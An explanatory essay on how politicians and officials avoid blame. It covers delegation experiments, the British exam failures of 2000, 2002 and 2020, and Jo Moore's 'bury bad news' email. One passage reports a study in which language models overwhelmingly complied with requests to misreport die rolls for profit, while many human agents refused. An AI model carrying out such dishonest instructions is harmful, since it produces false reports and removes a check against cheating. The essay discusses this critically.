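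*A cross-cultural replication of “citizens' blame of politicians for public service failure”* (Walker, James and colleagues, 2024) repeated the experiment with 3,600 people in the original Western setting, Hong Kong and South Korea. It found that contracting out to a private company did reduce blame, an effect the smaller original study had missed. The effects were typically weaker in Hong Kong and South Korea, which the researchers had expected and attributed to cultural differences. The simplest explanation for the different results is that contractors give politicians modest protection, which the original study's 250 people per group were too few to detect reliably. Attitudes to private firms may also differ between places and change over time, in which case the protection would too.

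In an American experiment, *Citizen Attributions of Blame in Third-Party Governance*, Marvel and Girth (2015) varied whether a public agency or a contractor provided a poor service, and how many links separated the provider from the politicians. They expected people to blame politicians less when the politicians seemed to have less control, but support for this was again mixed.

People may also assign responsibility to the staff without any prompting. Albrecht, Korac and colleagues (2025), in *Responsibility attribution, rewards, and sanctions for public service outcomes*, asked 2,277 people in Germany about changes in satisfaction with street cleaning. Respondents held the cleaning unit highly responsible whether satisfaction rose or fell. They held mayors less responsible overall, but more responsible for improvements than for declines, a pattern that favours mayors. Respondents were more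 willing to punish than to reward, as Weaver's negativity bias would predict. The study also separates responsibility from punishment, which many blame experiments combine, since a person can hold the cleaning unit responsible for dirty streets without thinking that anyone there deserves a penalty.

Participants in the Normaltown experiment read about the contractor on a website. A real politician would probably mention the contractor in an interview, and listeners might resent the attempt to pass the blame. *Judging the blame game* (Nowlan 2025), accepted by the *Journal of Public Administration Research and Theory*, examines how citizens react to blame shifting in public services. Miller and Reeves (2021) use survey experiments to compare leaders who accept blame in a crisis with leaders who deflect it.

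### Handing the decision to a machine

After Air Berlin went bankrupt in 2017, passengers noticed a sharp rise in Lufthansa's fares. Lufthansa said its automated booking system had responded to demand. This explanation did not appease the public, and the head of Germany's competition authority said that "companies can't hide behind algorithms". *Hiding Behind Machines* (Feier, Gogoll and Uhl, 2021) tested whether he was right.

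The researchers gave 149 people at a German university ten visual logic puzzles. Each participant then decided whether another person's bonus would depend on the participant's own answers or on an agent's. For about half of the participants, the agent was another participant. For the rest, it was an algorithm programmed to make as many mistakes as the people in the room. The person whose bonus was at stake could then raise or cut the delegator's pay by up to 40 units, worth four euros. Like the receivers in Zurich, the people making this choice stated in advance what they would do in each possible case.

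When things went well, delegating made no reliable difference to the reward. When the bonus was lost, participants gave on average 7.3 units to someone who had relied on their own answers and 8.3 to someone who had relied on another person's, a negligible gap. In the machine group, they gave 8.5 units to someone who had relied on their own answers and 13.0 to someone who had relied on the machine, a statistically significant gap (*p* = 0.041) worth about 44 cents.

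The experiment by Feier and colleagues is thin evidence for a general rule that delegating to a machine reduces blame. The researchers compared delegating with not delegating within each group. A significant result in only one group does not establish that delegating to a machine protects people better than delegating to a human, because the difference between the groups may be due to chance. The setting was also mild, since nobody had acted selfishly and participants on average rewarded the delegator even after a failure. Participants could not punish the human agent, so they could not shift a penalty from one person to another as the receivers in Zurich did.

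Feier and colleagues cite research on an "algorithmic outrage asymmetry", in which people are less outraged by discrimination when an algorithm causes it than when a human does. But they also cite an experiment by Strobel and Kirchkamp in which sharing a decision with a machine instead of another person made no significant difference to how responsible or guilty people felt.

The anthropologist Madeleine Elish argues that people who work alongside machines can become "moral crumple zones", named after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a collision. As Feier and colleagues summarise her account, these people can end up taking the blame for accidents they could not control. For example, a hospital might tell one nurse to watch twelve automatic drug pumps at once. If a pump delivers the wrong dose, the nurse could be blamed even if they had no way to prevent the error.

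Elish's idea is compatible with the experiment because the two concern different people. Feier and colleagues measured how people treated someone who chose to use a machine, while Elish was writing about someone who has to work with it. The hospital's managers could escape blame because a machine made the error, while the nurse was blamed for failing to notice it. No experiment described here had the same audience judge both people.

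An algorithm may also advise an official who keeps the final decision. Ethicists have worried that officials will rely too heavily on such advice, partly because they fear punishment if they depart from it. *The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers* (Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy, 2024) tested these concerns in two survey experiments about judges, with three representative American samples and predictions registered in advance. The results did not support the paper's hypothesis, which counts against any simple claim that following an algorithm's advice protects an official from blame.

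People do not seem to penalise others merely for delegating to a machine. In *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, participants responding to a language model's decisions behaved about as generously when their partner had chosen to delegate as when the model had taken over at random.

### Less blame and worse behaviour

People who delegate may receive less blame and may also behave worse, but one effect can occur without the other. In the Zurich game, delegation changed who was punished for unfair splits but hardly changed how many there were. With punishment in place, 38 per cent of groups ended with the unfair split when the decider could not delegate, and 39 per cent when the decider could. In other games, delegation has made outcomes worse. Bartling and Fischbacher cite work by Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber in which people who delegated felt less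 responsible and their agents felt that they were only carrying out orders.

Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, studied behaviour and did not measure blame. Their participants rolled a die ten times in private and earned one cent for each spot they reported, so anyone could make money by lying. Some reported the rolls themselves, while others instructed a machine to report for them in one of three ways:

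- writing a rule that stated which number to report for each roll;
- choosing a set of example reports, honest or dishonest, to train the machine;
- setting a dial somewhere between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit".

About 95 per cent of those who reported for themselves were honest. The figure fell to about 75 per cent among those who gave a machine explicit rules, about 50 per cent among those who gave it training examples and about 15 per cent among those who used the dial. People cheated most when they could ask for profit without spelling out the lie. No victim could punish them, so fear of punishment is unlikely to be the main reason. Köbis and colleagues argue that vague instructions make cheating feel less wrong, partly by letting people avoid seeing themselves as dishonest. A similar motive may explain why some deciders in Zurich delegated even when nobody could punish them.

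When participants instead wrote instructions in ordinary language, there was no evidence that they requested more cheating from machines than from people. About half the human agents refused a request to cheat fully, even though complying would have earned them more, while the language models overwhelmingly obeyed. Those models included GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which newer systems have replaced, so the rates may not hold today. Still, delegating to a person provides a safeguard that delegating to a machine may not, because a subordinate can refuse and can later tell an inquiry what the boss asked for.

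*Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* reports that delegating to machines made people behave better, whereas some other experiments find that it makes them behave worse. It used a game where a group must contribute enough money to avert a shared loss. Delegation may help when people have to commit to cooperating, but do harm when it lets them profit from a vague instruction.

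People also do not seem to seek out machines to avoid blame. In the puzzle experiment, 56 per cent delegated to the algorithm and 46 per cent to a person, a difference that could be due to chance. The people who expected to have made more mistakes were the most likely to delegate. When Köbis and colleagues let participants choose whether to use a machine, about half did so, whichever method of instruction was available, including the dial. Executives with lawyers and press officers may be better at recognising when delegating to a machine would protect them from blame.

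The two effects call for different remedies. If delegators escape blame, the public needs to know who made the choice. If they behave worse because their instructions are vague, making them write the instructions down would help. In the die game, five times as many participants were honest when they used explicit rules as when they used the dial, though some were still dishonest.

### What short scenarios leave out

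The experimenters in Zurich told the receivers who had chosen the unfair split. In a real scandal, who made the decision is often the main point in dispute, as it was between Howard and Lewis.

Unlike Lewis, the deputy in the game also had to stay silent. Outside the laboratory, delegation can leave someone with a grievance and inside knowledge, which a reporter or an opposition party can use. An experiment that measures blame a few minutes after the bad news may therefore find protection that would not last through a month of questions. James and colleagues similarly doubted that politicians could mislead people for long about who runs a widely used service, because residents have the means and the incentive to find out.

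The experiments could also underestimate how much delegation shifts blame. A participant reads one line about a contractor once, but a minister can repeat that line for years. Supporters and friendly newspapers will repeat it too, and some listeners will accept it out of party loyalty. An experiment set in an invented town with no political parties cannot measure how much this repetition and loyalty add to the effect.

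It is also unclear how much a politician gains from a drop of a few points in blame. James and colleagues argue that even a small reduction could help, because people usually need to be very dissatisfied before they complain or cast a protest vote. But they measured opinions rather than votes. Their participants also lacked the powers of a parliamentary committee or a court, which can call witnesses and may be able to demand documents.

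The experiments with machines also leave out part of a real dispute. Participants judged a person who had handed over a task, but they could not find out who had commissioned the machine, who had set its goals or who had ignored a warning about its mistakes. Those questions were harder to avoid in 2020, when an algorithm graded British pupils who could not sit their exams.

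## Three British exam failures: 2000, 2002 and 2020

British school-leavers need their exam grades to take up university places, so a mistake in the grades soon becomes a political problem. Ministers faced this problem in Scotland in 2000 and in England in 2002 and 2020. The service was much the same each time but was organised differently. In Scotland, a single agency ran the exams. England in 2002 had several exam boards with a regulator above them, which gave ministers more people to blame. In 2020 nobody sat the exams, and England's regulator used a statistical formula to work out the grades.

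### Missing results in Scotland

In 2000 Scotland introduced a new qualification called Higher Still, merged two exam boards into the Scottish Qualifications Authority (SQA), and brought in a new computer system to process the results, all at the same time. In late June the SQA's chief executive said the results would be ready for 10 August. On 9 August the SQA put out a press release claiming success, then told a press conference that 1,200 candidates had no results. By 20 August the number with missing or inaccurate results had reached about 16,700, roughly one candidate in nine.

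The SQA's chief executive resigned on 12 August. It was unclear which of two ministers was responsible for the SQA. The minister for lifelong learning apologised publicly but did not resign. The education minister, Sam Galbraith, moved to the environment post in a reshuffle that autumn, and his successor, Jack McConnell, promptly sacked the SQA's board.

### Grade boundaries in England

The English failure of 2002 took longer to come to light, because every candidate received a full set of A-level results. A-levels are the exams that English universities use to select students, and that year they included a new component called A2. In July the chair of the regulator, the Qualifications and Curriculum Authority (QCA), had met the heads of the three exam boards, and nobody took minutes. The heads understood that they were under pressure to limit the rise in top grades. An inquiry later identified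 104 exam units in which they had apparently moved the grade boundaries further than officially recommended.

On 1 September The Observer reported the case of a pupil with a record of A grades who had received unclassified grades. Estelle Morris, the education secretary, at first refused an independent inquiry, then appointed Mike Tomlinson, a former senior official, to lead one. When he issued his interim report on 27 September, she dismissed the QCA's chair, Sir William Stubbs. Morris resigned on 24 October.

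By then the exam boards had re-graded the work of 91,525 candidates. Only 1,945 received a higher overall grade, and 168 became eligible to switch to their first-choice university. The Scottish failure had affected far more pupils, but it was the English minister who resigned. Estimates of the damage had grown in Scotland and shrunk in England, but nobody knew the final number in either country when press coverage was at its height.

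### A retreat in stages

Hood, Jennings and colleagues (2007), in *Fighting Fires in Testing Times*, used these two failures to test the staged-retreat hypothesis. According to this idea, officials under attack give ground only when they have to. They begin by denying that there is a problem. If that becomes untenable, they admit the problem but deny responsibility for it, and they admit both only as a last resort. Each of these three stances can take three forms:

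| Deny the problem | Admit the problem, deny responsibility | Admit both |
|---|---|---|
| Deny it outright | Leave open who is responsible, for example by ordering an inquiry | Explain what went wrong |
| Concede a small problem, or call it the price of a good change | Say that somebody else is responsible | Offer an official apology, compensation or a remedy, or discipline staff |
| Deny it and attack the critics | Accept a minor or technical share | Accept personal blame, for example by resigning |

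The hypothesis predicts movement from left to right, but no particular order within a column. In one entry, sacking a subordinate counts as admitting responsibility, which is surprisingly generous to ministers. Michael Howard's dismissal of Derek Lewis would qualify, even though Howard insisted at the time that he was not at fault.

To measure the pressure on officials, Hood and colleagues collected every story about the failures in six newspapers per country for about 100 days after the results came out. They found 431 stories in Scotland and 231 in England, and graded the blame in each story on a five-point scale. The scale ran from favourable or negligible coverage, with even habitual critics quiet, to overwhelmingly hostile coverage, with calls for resignations and the government's own supporters joining the attack. They based each day's blame level on how many stories appeared and how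 harsh they were.

Ministers took 14 days in Scotland and 18 in England to make what Hood and colleagues counted as a full admission. The English figure, which is counted from the start of the heavy coverage about a month after results day, is hard to reconcile with the rest of the study. The only full admission in the list of Morris's main responses is her resignation on day 71, about five weeks after she first responded by denying responsibility. Tony Blair, the prime minister, whose son was one of the candidates, apologised publicly on day 50. That date fits the 18-day figure better, though Morris was still blaming "the system" at the time.

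The early responses did not follow the predicted order. In both countries ministers ordered inquiries before they denied that there was a problem, and offered remedies soon afterwards. The SQA first admitted fault two days before the results were due, and admitted it on 31 days in all. OCR, the English board whose grades needed most of the corrections, did so on five days, and the QCA never did. An agency can hardly deny a problem when thousands of results are missing, but denial is easier when the dispute is about grade boundaries. Hood and colleagues also thought that personality mattered, and that Morris and Galbraith might have behaved differently in each other's jobs.

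The evidence supports the hypothesis better if it is limited to the last step. In *Testing times*, a revised version of the study published in a journal in 2009, Hood, Jennings and three co-authors asked whether ministers accept personal blame only after exhausting the alternatives. They judged that the evidence partly supported this, but found no clear order among many of the other responses. A New Statesman article (2020) went further, presenting Jennings's staged retreat as a plan that politicians now use in most crises, but two exam failures cannot support so broad a claim. The pattern may also depend on the political system. *Confront or concede?*, a later book chapter, argues that the behaviour voters and politicians expect and accept differs between countries with a tradition of power-sharing and countries where one party usually governs alone.

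### The next day's newspapers

Hood and colleagues then asked whether any of the responses worked. Newspapers rarely drop a big story overnight, so the researchers first estimated how much of one day's blame carried over to the next. By their estimate, a score of 50 would fall to about 44 the next day in England and about 36 in Scotland if nothing else happened. They then chose the days on which ministers had made notable responses and compared the next day's score with the forecast. A score well below the forecast suggested that the response had calmed the press, and one well above it suggested the opposite.

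None of the eleven Scottish responses made a detectable difference. In England seven out of twelve did, two of them for the worse:

| Day | Morris's response | Effect on next day's blame score |
|---|---|---|
| 35 | Denied responsibility and refused an independent inquiry | +28.7 |
| 36 | Refused to reissue grades, ordered some re-marking and denied interfering | +34.1 |
| 37 | Promised a remedy and launched an independent inquiry | −38.0 |
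| 39 | Denied interfering and blamed the QCA | −43.8 |
| 40 | Denied involvement and offered to release minutes | −9.1 |
| 46 | Hit back at Stubbs's complaints about his dismissal | −27.7 |
| 63 | Repeated her promise of a remedy and offered universities money | −15.9 |

The study reports the day 40 effect as significant at 90 per cent confidence in its summary of the responses, but at 95 per cent in the text and detailed estimates. The estimate is about 2.4 times its standard error, which meets the 95 per cent standard, so the lower figure is probably a mistake.

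A larger difficulty is that each response was tested on a single day. The method can show that the next day's press was unusually harsh or mild, but not that the minister's response was the cause. On days 36 and 39 Morris combined a denial with some form of remedial action, yet blame rose sharply after the first and fell sharply after the second. Blaming the QCA may have made the difference, or the story may have surged for two days and then subsided, which would have produced similar figures whatever she said. The Scottish scores were more erratic to begin with, so a real effect there would have been harder to detect.

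Hood and colleagues concluded that ordering an inquiry did little to quieten the press, contrary to the common belief that ministers use inquiries to defuse criticism. The large fall in blame after day 37 fits that conclusion poorly, although Morris also promised a remedy that day. Blame fell the next day in half of the cases where Morris acted, compared with 2 per cent of those where she did nothing. This difference does not show that ministers should always respond, because they tend to speak up when coverage is hostile, and on a quiet day there is little blame to reduce.

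*Blame Avoidance in Comparative Perspective*, a follow-up by Hood, Jennings and Copeland, provides firmer evidence because it pools 106 responses by four heads of government, including Blair and Bill Clinton, who faced scandals over their personal conduct. Responses in general did not reduce blame. But when a leader personally admitted responsibility, the blame score fell by about six points the next day and about four more the day after. Hood and his co-authors say this matches their 2009 article. It only partly matches the 2007 paper, in which Morris's promises of remedies preceded several falls in blame but her resignation had no detectable effect. The comparison with exams is also limited, because leaders cannot blame someone else for their own personal conduct in the way a minister can blame an exam board for lost grades.

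### After the agency heads left

Scottish ministers had already ordered a review when the SQA's chief executive resigned on the third day. They had used two of their best defences, a review and a resignation, before anyone knew how many pupils had been affected, and they had nobody else of that rank to dismiss. The lifelong learning minister apologised in the second week, and a new round of criticism and denial began around day 28.

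In England, Stubbs denied he was at fault and attacked Morris. His allegations about ministers' involvement forced her to defend herself again, and she resigned less than four weeks after dismissing him. Hood and colleagues suggest that departures and dismissals brought at least a brief lull in the coverage, but their test found no effect on coverage the day after she dismissed him.

The head of OCR, the board that had produced most of the faulty grades, stayed in his job. OCR was not formally a public body, so Morris had no legal power to dismiss him. She could remove Stubbs, the regulator, who had attended the disputed July meeting. Like Lewis, Stubbs left with inside knowledge and a grievance, though Howard had survived Lewis's attacks.

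Tomlinson's inquiry did not identify a culprit either. According to Spiked's *Test of authority* (2002), he traced the failure to a change in the A-level system made without enough forethought. A Daily Telegraph columnist complained that his sole object was "to exonerate everybody". Spiked's writer thought that his refusal to blame individuals made the report more damning for the exam system. Morris, who held the top post in that system, still left office.

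Hood and colleagues noted that England had more layers of delegation than Scotland, but its ministers did no better at keeping their jobs. This counts against the view that delegation protects ministers, but two cases are too few to settle the question, especially since one minister may have been more willing to resign than the others.

### Grades without exams

On 18 March 2020 Gavin Williamson, the education secretary, announced the cancellation of that summer's exams in England because of Covid-19. Five days later the government told Parliament that exam boards would instead award calculated grades, with a spread similar to other years. The work fell to Ofqual, by then the exams regulator. Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020) explains how the regulator did this.

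Teachers sent in the grade they thought each pupil would have achieved and a ranking of the pupils in each subject. Ofqual considered the grades too generous. These grades would have raised the share of A-level entries awarded the top grade, A*, from 7.7 per cent in 2019 to 13.9 per cent. Most of the teachers Ofqual interviewed said they had predicted how pupils would do on a good day. Ofqual trusted the rankings more because research suggests that people are better at comparing pupils than at predicting their marks.

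Its model therefore used each school's past results in a subject to predict how many pupils would get each grade. It adjusted the prediction if the 2020 pupils had done better or worse in earlier exams than their predecessors. The teachers' ranking then determined which pupil got which grade.

Suppose that a small school enters 20 pupils for A-level chemistry, and that their earlier exam results are typical for the school. The teachers are optimistic:

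| Grade | Number given by teachers | Number predicted from past results |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 1 |
| B | 6 | 4 |
| C | 7 | 8 |
| D | 3 | 5 |
| E | 0 | 2 |

The pupil at the top of the ranking keeps an A, but the next three drop to a B. The fifth keeps a B, and the next five drop to a C. In total, 14 of the 20 pupils lose a grade. The last two get an E because somebody at the school has got one in most years, although their teachers expected no Es. If the school had hired an excellent chemistry teacher two years earlier and its results were climbing, the improvement would not have helped these pupils. Ofqual explained in a factsheet for schools that it ignored such trends because they were too unstable at most schools to predict the next year's results.

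Suppose a neighbouring school has equally optimistic teachers but only six chemistry pupils, and has never had many more. Where a school had fewer than 15 pupils in a subject, taking account of past years as well as the current one, Ofqual gave more weight to the teachers' grades, because no statistical model could reliably predict results for so few people. This school's results would therefore be closer to its teachers' optimistic grades. Ofqual acknowledged that results in some A-level subjects were much higher than usual for this reason.

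Ofqual reported that 96.4 per cent of calculated grades were the same as the teacher's grade or within one grade of it. In the invented chemistry class, the figure would be 100 per cent even though 70 per cent of the pupils lost a grade. The statistic was much less reassuring than it looked, because a single grade can decide whether a pupil gets into their chosen university.

Ofqual did, however, choose its model carefully. It compared several models using earlier results and chose the one that predicted grades most accurately without systematically disadvantaging particular groups. When it tested the model on the 2019 results, more than 90 per cent of predictions were within one grade in 51 of 55 A-level subjects, excluding schools with fewer than ten entries. Ofqual thought this broadly comparable to the consistency of ordinary exam marking, although exam marks are at least based on answers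 the pupils wrote themselves.

### Who left and who stayed

Schools gave out the A-level results on 13 August. Many pupils' grades were lower than their teachers had predicted, and protests followed. Within a week the government had stopped using the calculated grades to cap results. Ofqual's *Summer 2020 results analysis* (2020) records the final rule, which gave each pupil the higher of the teacher's grade and the calculated one.

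Responsibility for the reversal was also disputed. According to a question in the UK Parliament record, a Department for Education statement on 19 August implied that Ofqual had decided to allow the teachers' grades and that the department had agreed. Sally Collier, the head of Ofqual, resigned within the next few days. *Is the government dodging the blame for the exam results fiasco?* (Bush, 2020) reported on 26 August that Jonathan Slater, the department's top civil servant, would leave on 1 September. Williamson was still education secretary in November.

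Also on 26 August, the prime minister, Boris Johnson, told pupils at a school in Leicestershire that their grades "were almost derailed by a mutant algorithm", according to PublicTechnology's *Johnson blames ‘mutant algorithm’ for exams debacle* (2020). Kevin Courtney, the joint leader of the National Education Union, called the comments "brazen". Ofqual's *Requirements for the calculation of results in summer 2020* had set out the calculation step by step as binding rules for the exam boards. The calculation was meant to keep the spread of grades close to that of earlier years, as the government had told Parliament it should. The word "mutant" suggests instead that the algorithm had turned into something nobody intended.

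### The regulator's defence

Ofqual's chair, Roger Taylor, made that point to the House of Commons Education Committee on 2 September. In a written statement, Ofqual (2020) apologised for the distress it had caused, but said it had advised Williamson in March that the best option was to hold the exams with pupils sitting apart. Taylor said that Williamson then cancelled them and announced a system of calculated grades "without further consultation with Ofqual". A week later, Williamson told MPs that he had cancelled the exams only after serious discussions with several parties, Ofqual in particular (Hansard, *Awarding of Qualifications*, 2020). Both accounts could be true, since Williamson could have consulted Ofqual at length and then announced something else without going back to it.

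Taylor said that the minister decides policy and Ofqual carries it out within limits set by law. This resembled Howard's distinction between policy and operations, but now the agency was using it against the minister. According to Civil Service World's *A-Level row*, Taylor thought it unlikely that Ofqual could ever have delivered the policy successfully, though he accepted that Ofqual shared the responsibility. Billy Camden reported in FE Week that Taylor told the hearing it was a "fundamental mistake" to believe that the public would ever accept calculated grades.

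Ofqual also bore considerable responsibility. Robert Halfon, the committee's chair, noted that Taylor had confirmed Ofqual had the final say over the algorithm's development. In July the committee had warned that the model might treat some schools unfairly and had asked Ofqual to publish it immediately for public scrutiny, but Ofqual did not publish the details until results day. Yet on 27 July, in its *Letter to Heads of Centre* (2020), Ofqual had told head teachers that a short film and a factsheet gave "full details" of the model, and that the exam boards would make any adjustments precisely and on the basis of evidence. Williamson's order for a similar spread of grades did not require Ofqual to hold back the workings.

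### Whether the formula protected ministers

A fixed formula is a policy strategy in Hood's sense, because it removes the individual decisions that critics could attack. Nobody at Ofqual looked at a pupil's work and chose to turn an A into a B. In normal years this can protect everyone involved, because critics have no examiner to accuse of favouritism or minister to accuse of meddling.

In August 2020 Ofqual's formula protected the policy for less than a week. Its losses all came on a single morning, unlike the delayed pension cuts that Weaver described, and Hinterleitner and Sager would expect such sudden losses to cause anger. Pupils could also compare their results with their teachers' grades. Because the same calculation had affected pupils across the country, it was easier to argue that the whole system was unfair. If individual examiners had decided the grades, each family might have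 had to contest a separate judgement.

It was also clear who had set the formula's purpose. Holding down grade inflation rather than accepting the teachers' predictions was a choice, and the government had put its instruction in writing. Johnson could blame the algorithm, but he could not fire it or make it accept responsibility.

Williamson seems to have got more protection from the regulator than from its formula. In his *2020 Statement on the Education System*, given to the Commons on 1 September, Williamson (2020) attributed the grading system to "the independent regulator Ofqual". Civil Service World's *Education secretary fails to back officials over A-Level grades row* reports that when MPs on the Education Committee asked him whether Ofqual and his officials had got it wrong, he replied that the regulator had produced "a good and solid set of policies", but that calculated grades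 had not proved acceptable. This is consistent with the Zurich experiment, in which a deputy shielded the decider from blame better than a die did.

But Morris and Williamson both had a regulator to blame, and both had to answer damaging allegations from its chair, so the regulator's existence cannot explain why Morris left and Williamson stayed. Johnson's willingness to keep Williamson probably mattered, and the pandemic gave Williamson an excuse that Morris lacked. Williamson's reputation was less protected than his job, since the allegations about his part in the decision were now on the parliamentary record.

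Ofqual's independence could have worked against Williamson earlier. Stephen Bush wrote in the New Statesman that the regulator had done well at an impossible task, producing exam results without exams. But he held its leadership partly to blame, because an independent regulator ought to be able to say publicly that a task is impossible. Taylor told MPs about his doubts in September, after the grades had been replaced. If he had told them in April, Williamson would have had to defend the formula as his own choice before anyone used it.

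## Burying bad news and half-apologies: the email of 11 September 2001

An official who can neither deny bad news nor pass it to somebody else can still choose when to release it. Timing is the easiest presentational strategy because it requires no agency or formula, only a day when reporters are busy with something else. The best-known British example is an email that Jo Moore sent on 11 September 2001. Moore was special adviser to Stephen Byers, the secretary of state for transport, local government and the regions. Special advisers are temporary civil servants whom ministers choose personally and who, unlike other civil servants, may work for their minister's political advantage.

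### A very good day

Shortly after two that afternoon, British time, a second hijacked plane hit the World Trade Center. At 2.55, minutes before the first tower fell, Moore wrote to colleagues: "It's now a very good day to get out anything we want to bury." She added a suggestion: "Councillors' expenses?" (People usually quote her as calling it a good day to bury bad news, which is a paraphrase.)

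Alun Evans, the department's director of communications and the main recipient of the email, did not read it that day. He was in Byers's private office while officials tried to close the airspace over London. As Evans (2021) recalled in *'A good day to bury bad news'*, he had told his assistant to forward anything important, and the assistant sent Moore's message to several press officers. Evans thought Moore had put the idea in writing partly because she was at home watching the news, and partly because she liked to have a record to cite if colleagues ignored her wishes. He had quarrelled with her a few weeks earlier, so he is not a neutral witness. If he is right, Moore created the evidence against her partly to protect herself.

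The department did issue a press release about councillors' allowances and pensions on 12 September. Clement (2001), in *Infamous memo on expenses baffles specialists*, reported that it went out less than an hour before the deadline of the trade weekly, the Local Government Chronicle, so its journalists had little time to make inquiries. Even these specialists could not see what the department needed to bury, and the only sensitive point they found was a change of mind over which councillors could have pensions.

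Byers told MPs that the department had planned the date of the announcement the week before, according to Hansard (2001). He would not publish the emails that led to the announcement, so nobody outside the department could check his account. If it is accurate, Moore's suggestion may not have changed the timing of anything.

### The leak and the reprimand

The story broke on 8 October. How the email got out remains unclear. Evans thought a leak had become possible when his assistant forwarded it, while Stanley's *Jo Moore and Martin Sixsmith* says that someone read it aloud at an event and a guest from outside the civil service passed it to the media.

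Byers reprimanded Moore but kept her on, with the support of the prime minister, Tony Blair. Clement, Waugh and Grice (2001), in *Downing Street defends spin doctor's 'error of judgement'*, reported that Byers had done so without consulting Sir Richard Mottram, the department's top civil servant and Moore's line manager, who later gave her an official warning. Blair's office pointed out that she had written the email before anyone knew how many people had died. But the Rev David Smith, a cousin of one of the British victims, accused her of trying to bury news "of a fairly insignificant kind under the bodies of 6,000 people", the estimated death toll at the time. The email looked worse because the news was trivial, so Moore could not claim that anything important had been at stake.

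Suspicion then spread to announcements unrelated to councillors. In a Commons debate later that month, recorded in Hansard's *ministerial conduct dtlr*, the Conservative transport spokeswoman, Theresa May, listed other unwelcome news that the government had released since the attacks, including disappointing maths results for 11-year-olds and the cancellation of a planned athletics stadium. A Labour MP, Andrew Miller, asked whether the Conservatives would have kept quiet if ministers had held all this back for a month. They probably would not have, but after the leak ministers could hardly expect people to believe that they had chosen any release date in good faith.

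### An apology without questions

Moore's first apology was a written statement on 9 October. She said that it had been wrong to send the email, that she accepted responsibility and that she regretted it. A week later she apologised again on television.

The department arranged the second apology badly. *Chaotic press conference spells new disaster for 'spin doctor'* (Morris, 2001) reported that officials gave Sky News fifteen minutes' notice and admitted one camera crew and one agency reporter. Moore recited a statement from memory and took no questions. The other reporters, who were downstairs, received a transcript that differed from her words in almost every sentence.

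Jo Moore apologised in fairly direct terms. The Independent's *'Soft-focus' apology from embattled spin doctor fails to placate critics* quoted her as apologising for the "huge offence" she had caused by sending the email, which she called a "terrible error of judgment". She said she understood people's disgust and found it hard to believe she had done it. She also apologised for embarrassing the government, the department and Byers, and said she was grateful for another chance.

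May noted that Moore had apologised to Byers but not to the families of the dead. Tony Wright, the Labour chairman of the Commons Public Administration Committee, thought the apology "soft-focus" and late, and repeated his call for her dismissal. Blair's spokesman said it was time to move on.

### The funeral of Princess Margaret

On 14 February 2002 two newspapers reported that Moore had tried to schedule an announcement for the next day, the day of Princess Margaret's funeral. They quoted a stern email forbidding it, supposedly from Martin Sixsmith, who had replaced Evans. Byers later told the Commons that Sixsmith had sent no such email (Hansard, 2002).

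Sixsmith had, however, sent a different message. Brown and Dillon (2002), in *Whitehall rejoices at demise of Jo Moore*, quoted him telling Byers not to make an announcement about rail performance figures on the day of the burial, because the word had "too many connotations". According to Blair's spokesman in The Independent's *Number 10 scrambles to patch up civil war in Whitehall*, Sixsmith admitted on the day of the funeral that Moore had never mentioned it. Blair's office was trying to discredit Sixsmith at the time, so its version deserves some caution. But if that version is right, Moore lost her job over something she had not done. The accusation was easy to believe because of what she had written five months earlier.

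On 15 February Byers announced that Moore and Sixsmith had resigned. Moore had, but Sixsmith said he had not, and told his story to a Sunday newspaper. Byers told MPs that a very small number of press officers had made a "concerted attempt" to undermine the department.

On 7 May the department conceded that Sixsmith had been right. *Sixsmith given £180,000 to quit* (Grice and Clement, 2002) reported that the department had agreed to pay him £180,000. He would have accepted another civil service job if the government had said publicly that he had done nothing wrong, but Byers did not think Sixsmith should have one. Like Derek Lewis, Sixsmith had inside knowledge, a contract and a grievance. He had threatened to reveal details at an employment tribunal.

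Byers resigned on 28 May. According to The Independent's *Byers resignation*, he and Blair had to make sure the announcement did not coincide with a statement about the Millennium Dome, in case people accused them of burying bad news. Mottram moved to another department, and Blair abolished the one that Byers had led.

### How much the email caused

The Independent traced Byers's resignation directly to the email, but the same article listed other problems. He had quarrelled with the head of the rail company Railtrack over what was said at a meeting, and had denied receiving a warning about air traffic control's finances that his department later admitted was real. A committee of MPs had just condemned the government's ten-year transport plan. Stanley, who runs a website about the civil service, considers the Moore and Sixsmith affair "a storm in a teacup" and an ordinary breakdown in relations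 between a minister and his press office.

Stanley has a point about the breakdown, since Moore and the press office were already at odds before 11 September. But the email gave their quarrel a memorable phrase and made later accusations against Byers easier to believe. Evans and The Independent later made the story worse by placing the email after the towers collapsed, which removed the one mitigating fact that Blair's office had offered.

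Press reports later conflicted over who was to blame for keeping Moore. In February Brown and Dillon reported that Blair's office had wanted to drop her in October and that Byers had refused. In May, when Byers resigned, The Independent reported that Blair had made the decision, and quoted a friend of Byers who said, "He wanted to get rid of her. The powers that be wouldn't let him." Both men had defended her in public, and by the time keeping her looked like a mistake, it was hard to establish who had made the decision.

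The rules contributed to this confusion. In a debate recorded in Hansard (2003), Wright explained that special advisers formally came under civil service discipline, but that Mottram could not treat Moore like any other official while her minister protected her. Stanley doubts this and argues that Mottram could have dismissed her himself if he thought she deserved it. Wright wanted ministers to answer directly for the advisers they appoint. He also thought Moore should have left government as soon as she sent the email, which would have prevented many of the later difficulties.

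### Whether timing works

Moore's experience is a poor guide to whether timing an announcement to bury bad news usually works, because successful attempts go unnoticed. Financial markets offer a better test, because listed companies report their profits regularly and share prices show how quickly investors respond.

Stefano DellaVigna and Joshua Pollet (2009), in *Investor Inattention and Friday Earnings Announcements*, compared American companies' profit announcements on Fridays, when the coming weekend might distract investors, with those on other weekdays. On Fridays the share price's immediate response was 15 per cent weaker and its delayed response over the following weeks was 70 per cent stronger, while trading volume was 8 per cent lower. On these figures, a company that reports poor results on a Friday faces a weaker reaction at first, but its share price keeps falling as investors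 catch up. The delay might still benefit an executive who plans to sell shares on Monday.

*Are Friday Announcements Special?* (2016), by Roni Michaely, Amir Rubin and Alexander Vedrashko, disputed the finding. Companies choose when to report, so those that choose Fridays may differ from the rest. If firms whose shares barely move on any results day happened to prefer Fridays, the average Friday response would be weak even with every investor paying full attention. Michaely and his colleagues found that the companies that announced on Fridays drew weaker responses on other days too, and that the Friday effect disappeared once they allowed for this difference. This seriously weakens the evidence that Fridays hide bad news, though managers may still believe that they do.

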